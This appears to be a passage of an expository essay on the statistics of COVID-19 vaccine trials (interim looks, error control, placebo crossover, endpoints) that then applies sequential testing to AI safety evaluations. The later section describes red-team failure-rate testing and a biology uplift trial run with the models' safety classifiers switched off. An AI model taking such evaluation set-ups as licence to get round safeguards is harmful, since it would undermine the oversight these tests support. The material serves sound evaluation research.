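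Berry and colleagues also simulated human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. These do not depend on the epidemic, and took 221 days with 30 days of preparation or 311 days with 120. Critics of such trials estimated that preparing one would take at least a year or two. With preparation that long, the trial with interim looks would almost always finish first.

### A simulation of different two-group designs

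*Quantifying efficiency gains of innovative designs of two-arm vaccine trials for COVID-19* (Johnson, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) simulated 10,000 trials of each design, using a model of how infection spreads among households and workplaces. The simulated vaccine needed one dose and had 70% efficacy. About 32 people joined each day, and researchers followed each for 25 days. The trial normally ended after 24 "effective" cases, a count that gives less weight to people who probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work.

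One design gave the vaccine to half the participants throughout. The others used response-adaptive randomisation, changing the proportion every 25 days according to the results so far. Thompson sampling, for example, sets each person's chance of getting the vaccine equal to the current posterior probability that it works, though here that chance was kept between 20% and 80%. Both versions of Thompson sampling could also stop the trial early if the posterior probability reached 99%.

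| Assignment method | Average length | Average length without early stopping | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 91 days | Not applicable | 82% |
| Neyman (aims for the most power) | 85 days | Not applicable | 76% |
| Rosenberger (favours the better group, subject to power) | 92 days | Not applicable | 79% |
| Thompson sampling, slowed at first | 88 days | 94 days | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 81 days | 98 days | 74% |

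The power figures for the four adaptive methods include a correction for changes in the infection rate. Without it, if infections fall while the trial is assigning more people to the vaccine, the vaccine group will contain more people who joined late, when the risk was lower, and the vaccine will look better than it is.

Early stopping saved 17 days with Thompson sampling and 6 days with the slowed version. But the quickest design finished only 10 days sooner than equal groups and had eight percentage points less power. The length of individual trials of the same design also varied, with a standard deviation of 17 to 23 days, so a sponsor could easily see no saving. The simulation needed only 24 cases, compared with about 150 in the real trials, because it tested only whether the vaccine had any effect, with a one-sided error rate of 5%.

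Recruitment made a bigger difference than assignment. Ring recruitment, which enrols the contacts of known cases and the contacts of those contacts, needed 1,929 participants on average, while random recruitment needed 11,275 for almost the same power. This advantage depends on tracing contacts quickly and on most infections passing between people who know each other. Johnson and colleagues did not expect ring recruitment to suit a two-dose vaccine, because most of the infections would happen before the second dose could prevent them. It was therefore a poor fit for the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines.

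## Which errors were controlled and which were not?

The trial designs strictly limited the chance of declaring a vaccine effective against symptomatic COVID-19 when its efficacy was 30% or less. They limited false claims about severe disease less strictly, and did not limit false claims about subgroups, how long protection lasted, transmission or rare side effects. Early success also made some of these claims harder to test, because it led the companies to vaccinate their placebo groups.

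| Claim about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Did the design limit false positives? | Evidence at authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| It is more than 30% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 | Yes, to 2.5% | 8 cases in the vaccine group, 162 in the placebo group |
| It prevents severe COVID-19 | Partly, through a fixed testing order | 1 case and 4 cases after the second dose |
| It works in people aged 75 or over | No | 0 cases and 5 cases |
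| Protection lasts | No | A median of two months' follow-up |
| It reduces transmission | No | None |
| It has no rare side effects | No | About 18,900 vaccinated people in the main safety group |

### The primary endpoint

All four trials that Viele compared limited the chance of a false success to 2.5% across all their interim and final analyses, and Pfizer calculated a 2.1% chance for its trial. The limit applies to a narrow claim, which in Pfizer's case covered only people who had received both doses on schedule.

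Excluding people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and the error rate doesn't account for that. Pfizer excluded 311 people in the vaccine group for important protocol deviations up to seven days after the second dose, but only 60 in the placebo group, according to the FDA's briefing for its outside advisers, *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*. The imbalance is too small to change the result. About 0.9% of the placebo group fell ill, and at that rate the 311 would have had about three cases. Even ten times that rate would have raised the vaccine group's total from 8 to 37, well within the limit for success.

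### Errors across many vaccines

The 2.5% limit applied to each trial separately, so ten vaccines with 30% efficacy would have a 22% chance of producing at least one false success. By 8 December 2020, developers had launched 28 phase 3 trials of 13 candidates. If all 13 had been 30% effective and each had one trial, that chance would have been 28%. If each of the 28 trials could have supported a claim by itself, the chance would have been 51%.

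Regulators judge each vaccine on its own data, and there is a good argument for that. The number of competitors does not affect whether a vaccine works, and a developer should not face a harder test because others entered the field. For people who receive a vaccine, the important figure is the share of passing vaccines that are poor, which depends on the quality of the candidates. Suppose five of ten candidates have 30% efficacy and a 2.5% chance of passing, and the other five have 60% efficacy and a 90% chance. On average 0.125 poor vaccines and 4.5 good ones would pass, so about 3% of those that pass would be poor. If nine of the ten were poor, the share would be 20%.

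Correcting for ten vaccines would mean testing each at the 0.25% level instead of 2.5%. Each trial would then need about 242 cases, by the same formula that gave 150 in the first section. In a slow epidemic, waiting for the extra cases could delay a good vaccine by months.

The correction for ten vaccines would have made no difference to the Pfizer-BioNTech or Moderna results, but it would have moved the lower end of CureVac's efficacy interval from 31.0% to about 22%.

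The programme-wide rate matters more when someone chooses among the results. A government that plans to buy the first vaccine to pass has ten chances of buying a poor one, and a public that will relax its precautions as soon as any vaccine succeeds has ten chances of being misled. Judging each vaccine separately is reasonable for authorisation, but the funder of a whole programme should know that the programme-wide rate is 22%.

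### Severe disease and other secondary endpoints

Pfizer's secondary endpoints included COVID-19 from 14 days after the second dose, severe COVID-19, and COVID-19 defined by a broader list of symptoms. Pfizer and BioNTech tested the primary and secondary endpoints in a fixed order, which kept the chance of a false claim across the whole sequence within 2.5%. But there were too few severe cases to test the severe COVID-19 endpoint.

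*An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* reports one severe case in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group, counting from seven days after the second dose. The estimated efficacy is 75%, but an exact 95% interval runs from about −152% to 99.5%. Under the protocol's prior, the probability that efficacy against severe disease exceeded 30% was about 83%, below the 98.6% that the final analysis required for the primary endpoint. With only five cases, no vaccine could have met that standard, because the probability would have been 97.7% even if all five had been in the placebo group.

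Counting cases from the first dose gives the 1 to 9 split that Benkeser used, and a probability of about 98.3%. This is close to the threshold, but the count includes cases from before the vaccine had its full effect. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the FDA's advisers read that the secondary analyses "suggested benefit" against severe disease.

Moderna had much stronger evidence on severe disease, with no severe cases in the vaccine group and 30 in the placebo group. A vaccine with 30% efficacy would produce a split that lopsided in about one in eight million trials. Roughly one in six of Moderna's placebo cases was severe, compared with about one in forty of Pfizer's placebo cases after the second dose. Planners could hardly have predicted the number of severe cases.

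Pfizer also monitored whether the vaccine made the disease worse. An unblinded team checked each severe case as it arrived. Its rules used the probability that, if the vaccine made no difference, severe cases would be split between the groups at least as unfavourably to the vaccine as they had been. A probability of 5% or less triggered the stopping rule, and one below 11% triggered an alert. If the first four severe cases had all been in the vaccine group, they would have triggered the alert (6.25%), and a fifth in that group would have triggered the stopping rule (3.1%).

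The team applied this 5% threshold repeatedly, without making it stricter to account for the repeated testing. For a vaccine with no effect on severe disease, the chance of a false alarm was about 5% within the first ten severe cases and would have kept rising after that. This is sensible for a safety check, because a false alarm delays the trial, while a missed harm could affect thousands of people.

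### Subgroups, transmission and rare harms

The first published results covered 14 overlapping subgroups defined by age, sex, race, ethnicity and country. No testing order controlled the false-positive rate for claims about these subgroups, and many had few cases. Among people aged 75 or over, all five cases were in the placebo group, so the estimated efficacy was 100%, with an interval from −13% to 100%. By March 2021 this age group had 1 case among the vaccinated and 26 in the placebo group, and the interval had narrowed to between 77% and almost 100%.

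Comparisons between trials are equally unreliable. Among people over 65, efficacy was 95% for Pfizer's vaccine (1 case in the vaccine group and 19 in the placebo group) and 86% for Moderna's (4 and 29). The exact confidence intervals are about 67% to almost 100% for Pfizer and about 61% to 96% for Moderna, so chance could easily explain the difference. The advantage of AstraZeneca's half dose was also a subgroup finding, and it almost vanished in later cases.

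The trials counted people who fell ill, so their main results could not show whether vaccinated people still caught the virus and passed it on. A rapid review, *Efficacy and safety of four COVID-19 vaccines in preventing SARS-CoV-2 infection*, reported that the AstraZeneca vaccine's efficacy against infections with no symptoms or unknown symptoms was only 22% (interval −10% to 45%). A later nationwide study, *Evaluating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness across epidemiologic designs*, estimated that the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was 71% effective against any infection and 96% effective against severe, critical or fatal disease. Preventing infections must have reduced transmission somewhat, but the study did not measure how often vaccinated people infected others.

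Pfizer's main safety group included about 18,900 vaccinated people. A side effect with a true rate of one in 10,000 had about an 85% chance of appearing at least once among them, but a single case would look like coincidence. A much rarer side effect would probably not have appeared at all.

### Why early success exaggerates the effect

As with Moderna's first boundary, a moderately effective vaccine usually needs some luck to succeed early, so its estimated efficacy tends to be too high. The size of the error depends on the true efficacy. For example, at 94 cases the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine could pass only if at most 26 were in the vaccine group. A vaccine with 60% efficacy would average about 27 cases in that group, so slightly fewer than half of such trials would pass. The successful ones would average about 23, for an estimated efficacy of 67%. The table repeats the calculation for other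 vaccines, using a normal approximation.

| True efficacy | Chance of success at 94 cases | Typical estimate if the trial succeeds | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 65% | 15 points |
| 60% | 47% | 67% | 7 points |
| 70% | 88% | 72% | 2 points |
| 80% | Above 99% | 80% | Under 0.1 points |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 95% | None |

If a vaccine had 95% efficacy, the vaccine group would have between four and five cases on average. The result would miss the boundary only if chance added more than 20 cases to that group.

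Early success also leaves the size of the effect uncertain, even when the estimate isn't exaggerated. Viele compared two splits of cases between the vaccine and placebo groups, 6 to 26 and 53 to 111, and asked which was more compelling. Both met Pfizer's criterion. The first points to higher efficacy, but it leaves open whether the vaccine is 60% or 90% effective, a difference that matters a great deal for public health.

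Viele also forecast Pfizer's final result from an interim efficacy of about 90%. The forecast was too low; the final estimate was 95%. Viele suggested that immunity might have been increasing over time. A simpler explanation is that Pfizer had announced only that efficacy was above 90%, so 90% was a minimum rather than an estimate.

### The first result and the six-month follow-up

The companies later published results up to 13 March 2021. Among participants without earlier infection, the vaccine group had 77 cases and the placebo group had 850, an efficacy of 91.3% (95% interval, 89.0% to 93.2%). That is 3.7 percentage points below the 95.0% on which the FDA based its authorisation.

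Exaggeration and waning protection are both possible reasons for a fall like this. The results by time since the second dose help to tell them apart.

| Time since second dose | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days to under 2 months | 96.2% | 93.3% to 98.1% |
| 2 months to under 4 months | 90.1% | 86.6% to 92.9% |
| 4 months or more | 83.7% | 74.7% to 89.9% |

With more cases, the efficacy estimate for the early months was 96.2%, slightly above the original result. It should have dropped if luck had inflated the original result. The March figures include 69 more cases in the vaccine group and 688 more in the placebo group than the November figures. Efficacy calculated from these additional cases alone is about 90.6% after allowing for follow-up time. They occurred, on average, longer after vaccination than the earlier cases.

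Waning therefore explains the decline better than exaggeration does. New variants were spreading during the later follow-up, so some of the apparent waning could come from changes in the virus.

The extra months of data resolved the question about severe disease. By March, 31 severe cases had occurred since the first dose, 30 of them in the placebo group. Efficacy against severe disease was 96.7%, with an interval from 80.3% to 99.9%. The interval from the November data had run from 20% to nearly 100%.

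According to *Vaccine Development during a Pandemic*, updated estimates can be too optimistic if participants learn which group they were in after the first success, or if a developer picks a convenient cut-off date.

### Losing the placebo group

Pfizer and BioNTech had planned to follow participants for two years. In December 2020 they told the FDA's advisers that they had an "ethical responsibility" to vaccinate the 22,000 placebo recipients once the vaccine was authorised, according to Associated Press' *US experts convene to decide whether to OK Pfizer vaccine* (2020). As a compromise, they proposed to vaccinate them gradually, in an order based on age, health and other factors, so that a 70-year-old would receive the vaccine before a healthy 30-year-old.

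From that month, participants aged 16 or over could learn whether they had received the vaccine or the placebo once they became eligible for vaccination under national or local recommendations, and the companies offered the vaccine to those who had received the placebo. By 13 March 2021, only 8% of the vaccine group and 6% of the placebo group had six months or more of blinded follow-up after the second dose. Most placebo recipients had been vaccinated by the time the companies published those results.

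The argument for offering the placebo group the vaccine is strong. Volunteers had accepted a risk for other people's benefit, and the companies now knew how to protect them. The placebo group had 850 cases in about 6,000 person-years, or 14% a year. At that rate, keeping 20,000 people on the placebo for another six months would have meant about 1,400 cases, most of them preventable. The companies also could not have forced anyone to stay. Participants who became eligible for a vaccine elsewhere could have left, and they would probably have differed from those who stayed.

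One argument against vaccinating the placebo group early was that doses were scarce. A healthy 30-year-old outside the trial had to wait months for a dose, so a similar volunteer kept on the placebo until the same date would have been no worse off than the public. The placebo group was also the only randomised source of evidence on how long protection lasted and whether harms appeared later, and millions of people would rely on that evidence.

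Doshi, a pharmacy researcher and associate editor of *The BMJ*, warned the FDA's advisers in his slides, *Let's be cautious and first see the full data* (2020), that emergency authorisation would undermine placebo-controlled follow-up. He suggested expanded access instead, which lets people receive a product still under investigation. This would have preserved the trial for longer, but expanded access requires consent and oversight much like a trial's, so it is poorly suited to vaccinating millions of people during a winter surge.

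Two designs offered a compromise. In the first, delayed vaccination, placebo recipients wait for a fixed period or until the public programme reaches their group. Pfizer's proposal resembled this, but it would have ended the comparison first among older people, who were most likely to provide information about severe disease. In the second, waiting times are assigned at random, which would have kept the groups comparable throughout.

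With a blinded crossover, everyone returns for a second course. Placebo recipients get the vaccine, vaccine recipients get the placebo, and nobody learns who had which first. Everyone is then protected, and researchers compare people vaccinated early with people vaccinated recently. If the early group has R times the case rate of the recent group, the efficacy of the older vaccination is

VE (early) = 1 − R × (1 − VE (recent))

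Suppose recent vaccination is 95% effective and people vaccinated early fall ill twice as often as people vaccinated recently. The efficacy of early vaccination is then 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 90%. The trial can therefore measure waning without an unvaccinated group.

The calculation assumes that recent vaccination works as well after the crossover as it did before, and a new variant could make that false. If efficacy fell equally in both groups, R would stay at 1 and the trial would not detect the decline. A crossover also can't detect a late side effect that occurs at a constant rate in everyone vaccinated. It requires tens of thousands of extra visits, and half the participants receive injections they don't need.

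Researchers had to use observational studies, which compare people who chose vaccination with people who did not. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccine effectiveness against infection, symptomatic and severe COVID-19*, a systematic review, reports that effectiveness against severe disease averaged 86% and stayed above 90% through day 175. In the studies that separated age groups, however, it fell by day 200 to 74% in people under 65 and 62% in older people. The studies defined severe disease differently, and their results varied far more than chance would explain. A trial that kept its placebo group would have given one estimate under one definition, though from fewer severe cases.

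### The case against the endpoints

*Will covid-19 vaccines save lives?* (Doshi, 2020), published in October 2020 before any results, argued that the trials would not answer the questions people cared about. None was designed to detect fewer hospital admissions, intensive care stays or deaths, or to show whether a vaccine interrupted transmission. According to Pink Sheet, some of the FDA's advisers agreed that month. They thought that preventing mild illness was of little value if vaccinated people still carried and spread the virus without symptoms, and they favoured severe disease as the endpoint.

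The main reply is that severe cases were too rare. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial recorded 31 severe cases in seven and a half months, during an epidemic far worse than the planners had assumed, and a trial designed around severe disease would have needed about 150. A vaccine that prevents symptomatic illness also plausibly prevents severe illness, since severe COVID-19 normally begins with symptoms.

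A trial could also have made both symptomatic and severe disease primary endpoints and corrected for the extra chance of a false positive. A December 2020 proposal simulated a trial of 27,000 people, with a vaccine 60% effective against symptomatic disease and 90% effective against severe disease. Testing symptomatic disease alone gave 80% power, and a combined test gave 93%. The combined test would have given severe disease more weight without requiring 150 severe cases. A significant result would not have proved protection against severe disease, because strong results on milder illness could produce it.

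Doshi was right about deaths, because the Pfizer-BioNTech trial could not show that the vaccine saved lives. In the blinded part of the trial, up to March 2021, 15 people in the vaccine group and 14 in the placebo group died from any cause. *COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness*, a review of studies from the first half of 2021, reports that the same vaccine was 82% to 97% effective against hospitalisation and 94% to 98% effective against death. These studies were observational, so differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people could affect the figures, but the apparent effect is very large.

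In his December slides, Doshi also questioned the 95% efficacy estimate. Participants might have guessed from side effects such as fever and fatigue that they had received the vaccine. Under the protocol, investigators were not to treat symptoms shared by COVID-19 and vaccine side effects as possible COVID-19 in the week after each injection, unless they judged COVID-19 more likely. Vaccinated people also took more painkillers, which could hide symptoms and lead to fewer tests.

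These are real weaknesses, but they can't explain a result this large. The side effects usually appeared within a day or two of an injection and passed quickly, and the primary endpoint counted only illness that began at least seven days after the second dose. If the vaccine had been 30% effective, the vaccine group would have had about 113 cases, given the 162 in the placebo group. The trial recorded 8, so it would have had to miss 93% of the vaccine group's cases and none of the placebo group's.

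The timing also counts against the idea that guesses about the injection changed who reported symptoms. If they had, the groups should have begun to differ within days of the first dose, but they began to diverge at about day 12, when an immune response would be expected. In the six-month results, the share of people who reported symptoms but had no valid test was small and slightly higher in the placebo group. That doesn't rule out that some vaccinated people never reported their symptoms, which is one reason Doshi wanted the raw data made public.

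Doshi's objection to the definition of severe disease is harder to dismiss. A confirmed case counted as severe if the patient's blood oxygen level was 93% or lower, and Doshi cited a study in which about one in 20 people aged 65 or over, living at home without symptoms, had a level of 92% or less. Some of the ten severe cases reported in November may therefore have been mild. The definition was the same for both groups, so it did not favour the vaccine. But the early split, with one severe case in the vaccine group and nine in the placebo group, is weaker evidence about hospital admissions than the word "severe" suggests.

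A larger trial of the same kind, or a different primary endpoint, would not have settled whether the vaccine reduced transmission. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, proposed following the first efficacy trials with cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole communities instead of individuals. If unvaccinated people in the vaccinated communities also fell ill less often, that would be direct evidence that the vaccine reduced spread. Where such trials were not possible, the expert wanted very good surveillance using electronic health records, especially for safety.

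## Can AI safety experiments use planned early looks?

Some AI safety experiments can use planned early looks almost exactly as the vaccine trials did. The closest match is a comparison of how often two versions of a model fail, as long as each failure is independent of the others. Randomised trials of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks also have a suitable design, but there may be almost no successes to analyse at an early look. Tests of what a single model can do are the poorest match, because they have no control group and experts can disagree about what counts as a success.

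| Experiment | Equivalent of a COVID-19 case | Equivalent of the placebo group | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two safety-training methods | A failure, such as a harmful answer | The model trained with the usual method | Answers to the same prompt tend to fail together |
| Randomised trial of AI help with a dangerous task | A participant who completes the task | Participants with the internet but no AI | Few participants complete it |
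| Capability test of one model | A task the model completes | None, only a fixed threshold | Scoring is open to dispute |

AI developers can send thousands of prompts to a model in a day, while vaccine trials have to wait for enough participants to be infected. Early looks at AI safety experiments therefore mainly save computing and human grading.

### Two safety-training methods and 164 failures

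Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model with its usual safety method and another with a new method, sends each the same number of prompts, and counts the harmful answers. The new method's efficacy is the share of harmful answers it prevents. This determines the second copy's share of all harmful answers, just as a vaccine's efficacy determines the vaccine group's share of cases.

The Pfizer-BioNTech boundaries therefore apply unchanged if failures are independent. The first look comes after 32 failures across both methods, and the new method would pass if it produced 6 or fewer. The last comes after 164, and it would pass with 53 or fewer. A method that prevented only 30% of failures would have about a 2% chance of passing across all five planned looks. If the usual method fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.4%, the developer needs about 2,300 prompts per method to reach the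 first look and about 11,700 to reach the last.

The developer has to send the prompts in random order. Test sets often group prompts by topic, and an early look at prompts sent in that order would compare the methods only on the first few topics. Both copies must also have answered the same number of prompts at each look, because the boundaries are calculated for groups of equal size.

Both copies can answer the same prompts, whereas no one in a vaccine trial could receive both the vaccine and the placebo. A prompt on which both copies fail adds one failure to each side, so it gives little evidence about which method is better. If each copy answers each prompt once, using the same prompts makes the split of failures between the copies vary less by chance than the stopping boundaries assume, so the boundaries are slightly stricter than necessary. A test designed for paired answers would need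 fewer prompts.

Failures may also be so rare that the count never reaches 32, so the plan needs a maximum number of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model failing on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

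Distinguishing a given failure rate from half that rate is harder. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure change the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends attacks that succeed often against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones. In one invented example, an attack campaign works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and a single unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts.

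### Several answers to one prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often collect several answers per prompt. These tend to succeed or fail together, because some prompts are harder to handle safely than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. With m answers per prompt, the variance of an average increases by a factor known as the design effect, for which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula from survey statistics:

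design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose each training method gets its own set of prompts, with ten answers to each, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 164 failures then carry about as much information as 44 independent ones (164 ÷ 3.7), and the correct confidence interval is almost twice as wide as one that treats the answers as independent.

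If the developer ignored this and kept the limit of 53, a method that prevented only 30% of failures would pass the final look about 12% of the time instead of 1.2%. The earlier looks would add more false positives. If the developer widened its intervals correctly but still stopped at 164 failures, the experiment's power to detect a method that prevents 60% of failures would fall from about 90% to about 39%.

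Measured correlations are often at least this large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, ρ was 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same item ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

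Different questions can be correlated too. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has groups of about 45 questions based on the same rule, with a correlation near 0.9 within each group. The whole benchmark therefore provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. When the researchers treated each rule as one observation, none of the gaps between the closest top models was statistically significant.

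The simplest remedy is to collect one answer per prompt and use more prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the variance was barely inflated in a large set of human preference judgments, because few of them shared a prompt. If good prompts are scarce, the developer can keep ten answers per prompt and multiply the number of failures required at each look by 3.7. The first look then comes at about 118 failures and the last at about 607. In the example above, each method would need about 4,300 prompts and 43,000 answers, compared with about 11,700 of each when collecting one answer per prompt.

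Collecting more answers per prompt soon adds little, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. If that correlation is ρ, the answers to one prompt can never provide more information than 1 ÷ ρ independent answers. At a correlation of 0.3 that limit is 3.3 independent answers, and ten answers already provide as much information as 2.7.

A third remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit and count it as one failure if any of its ten answers is harmful. This suits a developer worried about users who retry a prompt until it works, but it changes the primary endpoint, so the developer has to choose it in advance.

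If both copies answer the same prompts, the design effect of 3.7 is the wrong correction. According to *Who Gets Named*, shared prompts make a comparison between models more precise, so correcting for the clustering of answers by prompt would adjust in the wrong direction. The tester should instead compare the two copies within each prompt. The precision of that comparison depends on how much the difference between the copies varies from prompt to prompt.

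The developer also has to estimate the correlation, and can't do this properly from blinded data. In one comparison in *Who Gets Named*, the design effect was 3.83 when calculated within each group and 5.35 when the groups were pooled, because pooling counts the difference between the groups as variation between prompts. As in the vaccine trials, a separate statistician could do the within-group calculation without telling the developer which method was ahead.

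### Checking after every result

Evaluators of language models have begun to use group sequential boundaries and always-valid tests, which let them check after every result. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process, a running score that starts at 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the score averages at most 1 no matter when the tester stops and, like a gambler's money in a fair game, has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40.

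In the example of two training methods, suppose the developer tracks the likelihood ratio of 60% efficacy against 30% and declares success when the ratio reaches 40. To succeed at 32, 62, 92, 120 and 164 total failures, the new training method could have at most 4, 14, 25, 35 and 50 of them. The vaccine rule allows 6, 15, 25, 35 and 53. The limits are only slightly stricter, at the start and the end, and the developer can look as often as it likes and continue past 164 failures.

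An always-valid confidence interval contains every value that such a test has not yet rejected. The tester can watch the interval narrow and stop when it is precise enough. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that testers often stop evaluations early anyway, because the budget runs out or a provider withdraws a model, and that this invalidates tests designed for a fixed sample. When results are correlated, it calculates the evidence from independent blocks instead of single answers.

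In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) borrowed most directly from clinical trials. They used software written for drug trials to apply Pocock's boundary to the results of 206 models that interpret images and text. Stopping when a model's score was known to within 2.5 points required 20% of the full evaluation, compared with about 30% for a margin of 2 points and about half for 1.5 points.

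They also compared about 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. The method usually saved at least 60% of the work when the scores differed by more than 2 points, but it typically needed every question when they differed by less than 1.2 points. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. That comparison favours the sequential method because it could use up to 14,400 questions.

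These savings are measured against running the whole benchmark. A developer that knew roughly how much scores vary could choose a smaller fixed sample in advance and avoid much of the same work without early looks. Arviv and colleagues assume independent answers and don't correct for comparing many pairs. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) concludes that savings depend on how difficult the comparison is, and that early stopping is reliable only with a valid sequential rule.

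According to *CELEUS* (2026), an earlier stopping method called Cer-Eval groups questions using the same results it uses to calculate its intervals, and its proof does not cover this. *CELEUS* proposes a replacement that uses e-processes and a small model's predictions for the questions not yet graded. The replacement reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than the methods it was compared with.

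Early stopping can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of questions. *CELEUS* accounts for this by widening its intervals by a margin that depends on the size of the whole set, not on how many answers the tester grades. If half of a 5% error allowance goes to this margin, it is about 4.7 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 1.5 points for 10,000. A developer with 1,000 questions can't estimate a failure rate among users to within 2 points this way, even by grading every answer.

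Other methods reduce the grading further by choosing which questions to grade. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses older models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right, then chooses each next question based on those predictions. The interval stays valid whenever grading stops. In *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026), comparisons between pairs of small, old models needed 55% and 80% fewer graded questions than the full set. These comparisons showed only that the larger model was better on at least one of ten groups of questions, which is a weak claim to base a safety decision on.

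A safety comparison usually needs people to judge whether answers are harmful, and their time is expensive. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines a few human labels with an AI judge's verdicts to decide whether an update made a model better, worse or about the same. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a fixed limit no matter when labelling stops. For a 5% limit, each test has to reach a score of 40. The method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two sets of real model updates.

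Zhou and colleagues also identify a problem with having people check mainly the answers the judge is unsure about. If people rarely check the answers it is confident about, a single confident mistake would count very heavily. The test has to allow for such a mistake, so evidence accumulates slowly. In their experiments, the usual version of this strategy needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. They also warn that a judge can overstate the gain from an update if it shares the biases of the signal used to develop the update. A developer that trains a model to satisfy an AI judge should therefore be wary of testing the model with a similar judge.

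### Fixing the plan in advance

A success boundary limits false positives only if the tester sets it, and the rest of the test, before seeing results. This matters even more for AI tests than for vaccine trials because AI tests are so easy to repeat. A developer that dislikes a result can change the prompt's wording or the randomness of the answers and run the test again the same afternoon.

The usual protection is preregistration, a dated public record of the plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for recording the exact model version, the settings and the full text of every prompt. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides a reporting format that includes whether a test's developers published their plan before building the test.

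*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its program checked the model's identifier after every answer and stopped if the identifier had changed. Vaccine developers didn't need this check because the vaccine stays the same throughout a trial.

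The strictest arrangement is to register a test for models that do not exist yet, so that nobody can try the analysis on them beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the whole protocol on 25 March 2026 and then ran it on six models released later. It treated the result from the first of these, Grok 4.20, as confirmatory and the others as exploratory.

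Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) preregistered three hypotheses in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, about a method for predicting how a model will behave once released. The method takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves in each of 20 ways. The first hypothesis was that these counts would predict GPT-5.4's behaviour after release better than assuming no change from the previous model. The data did not support it (p = 0.66).

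The second hypothesis, that the method would beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts, passed narrowly (p = 0.047). The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and the audit found none. The researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at GPT-5.4's behaviour, but those predictions reflected a change they made to the method after the model's release.

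### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the AI safety experiment that most resembles a vaccine trial in form. It tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

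The primary endpoint was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The planners had expected 40.4% and 18.8%, or about 45 completions in total instead of nine. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

A case-driven design would have waited for more completions, but at the observed rate, 32 completions would have required about 540 participants, and 164 would have required about 2,800. Early looks could not have solved this problem, because the researchers randomised everyone in one batch. A look could have shortened the eight weeks but could not have changed the number of participants.

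Recruiting in waves would have helped, because after the first wave the researchers could have counted completions in both groups combined, without learning how many came from each, and then enlarged the trial or chosen a more common endpoint. But AI models change faster than a laboratory course can run. GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so later waves would have tested different models from the first.

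The null hypothesis also needs to change if a developer wants to use such a trial to show that a model is safe to release. In a vaccine trial, the null hypothesis is that the vaccine does too little, so weak data lead to no approval. Hong and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that AI does not help, so weak data look reassuring. Even if AI doubled the completion rate, about one in seven trials with nine completions would have four or fewer of them in the AI group.

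To protect the public, the trial should have to reject the null hypothesis that AI gives dangerous help, for example that it doubles the completion rate. With 32 completions and a 2.5% error rate, the trial could reject this only if at most 15 were in the AI group, so an even split would not be enough. An early look for signs of harm could use a more lenient threshold, as Pfizer's check for worse disease did.

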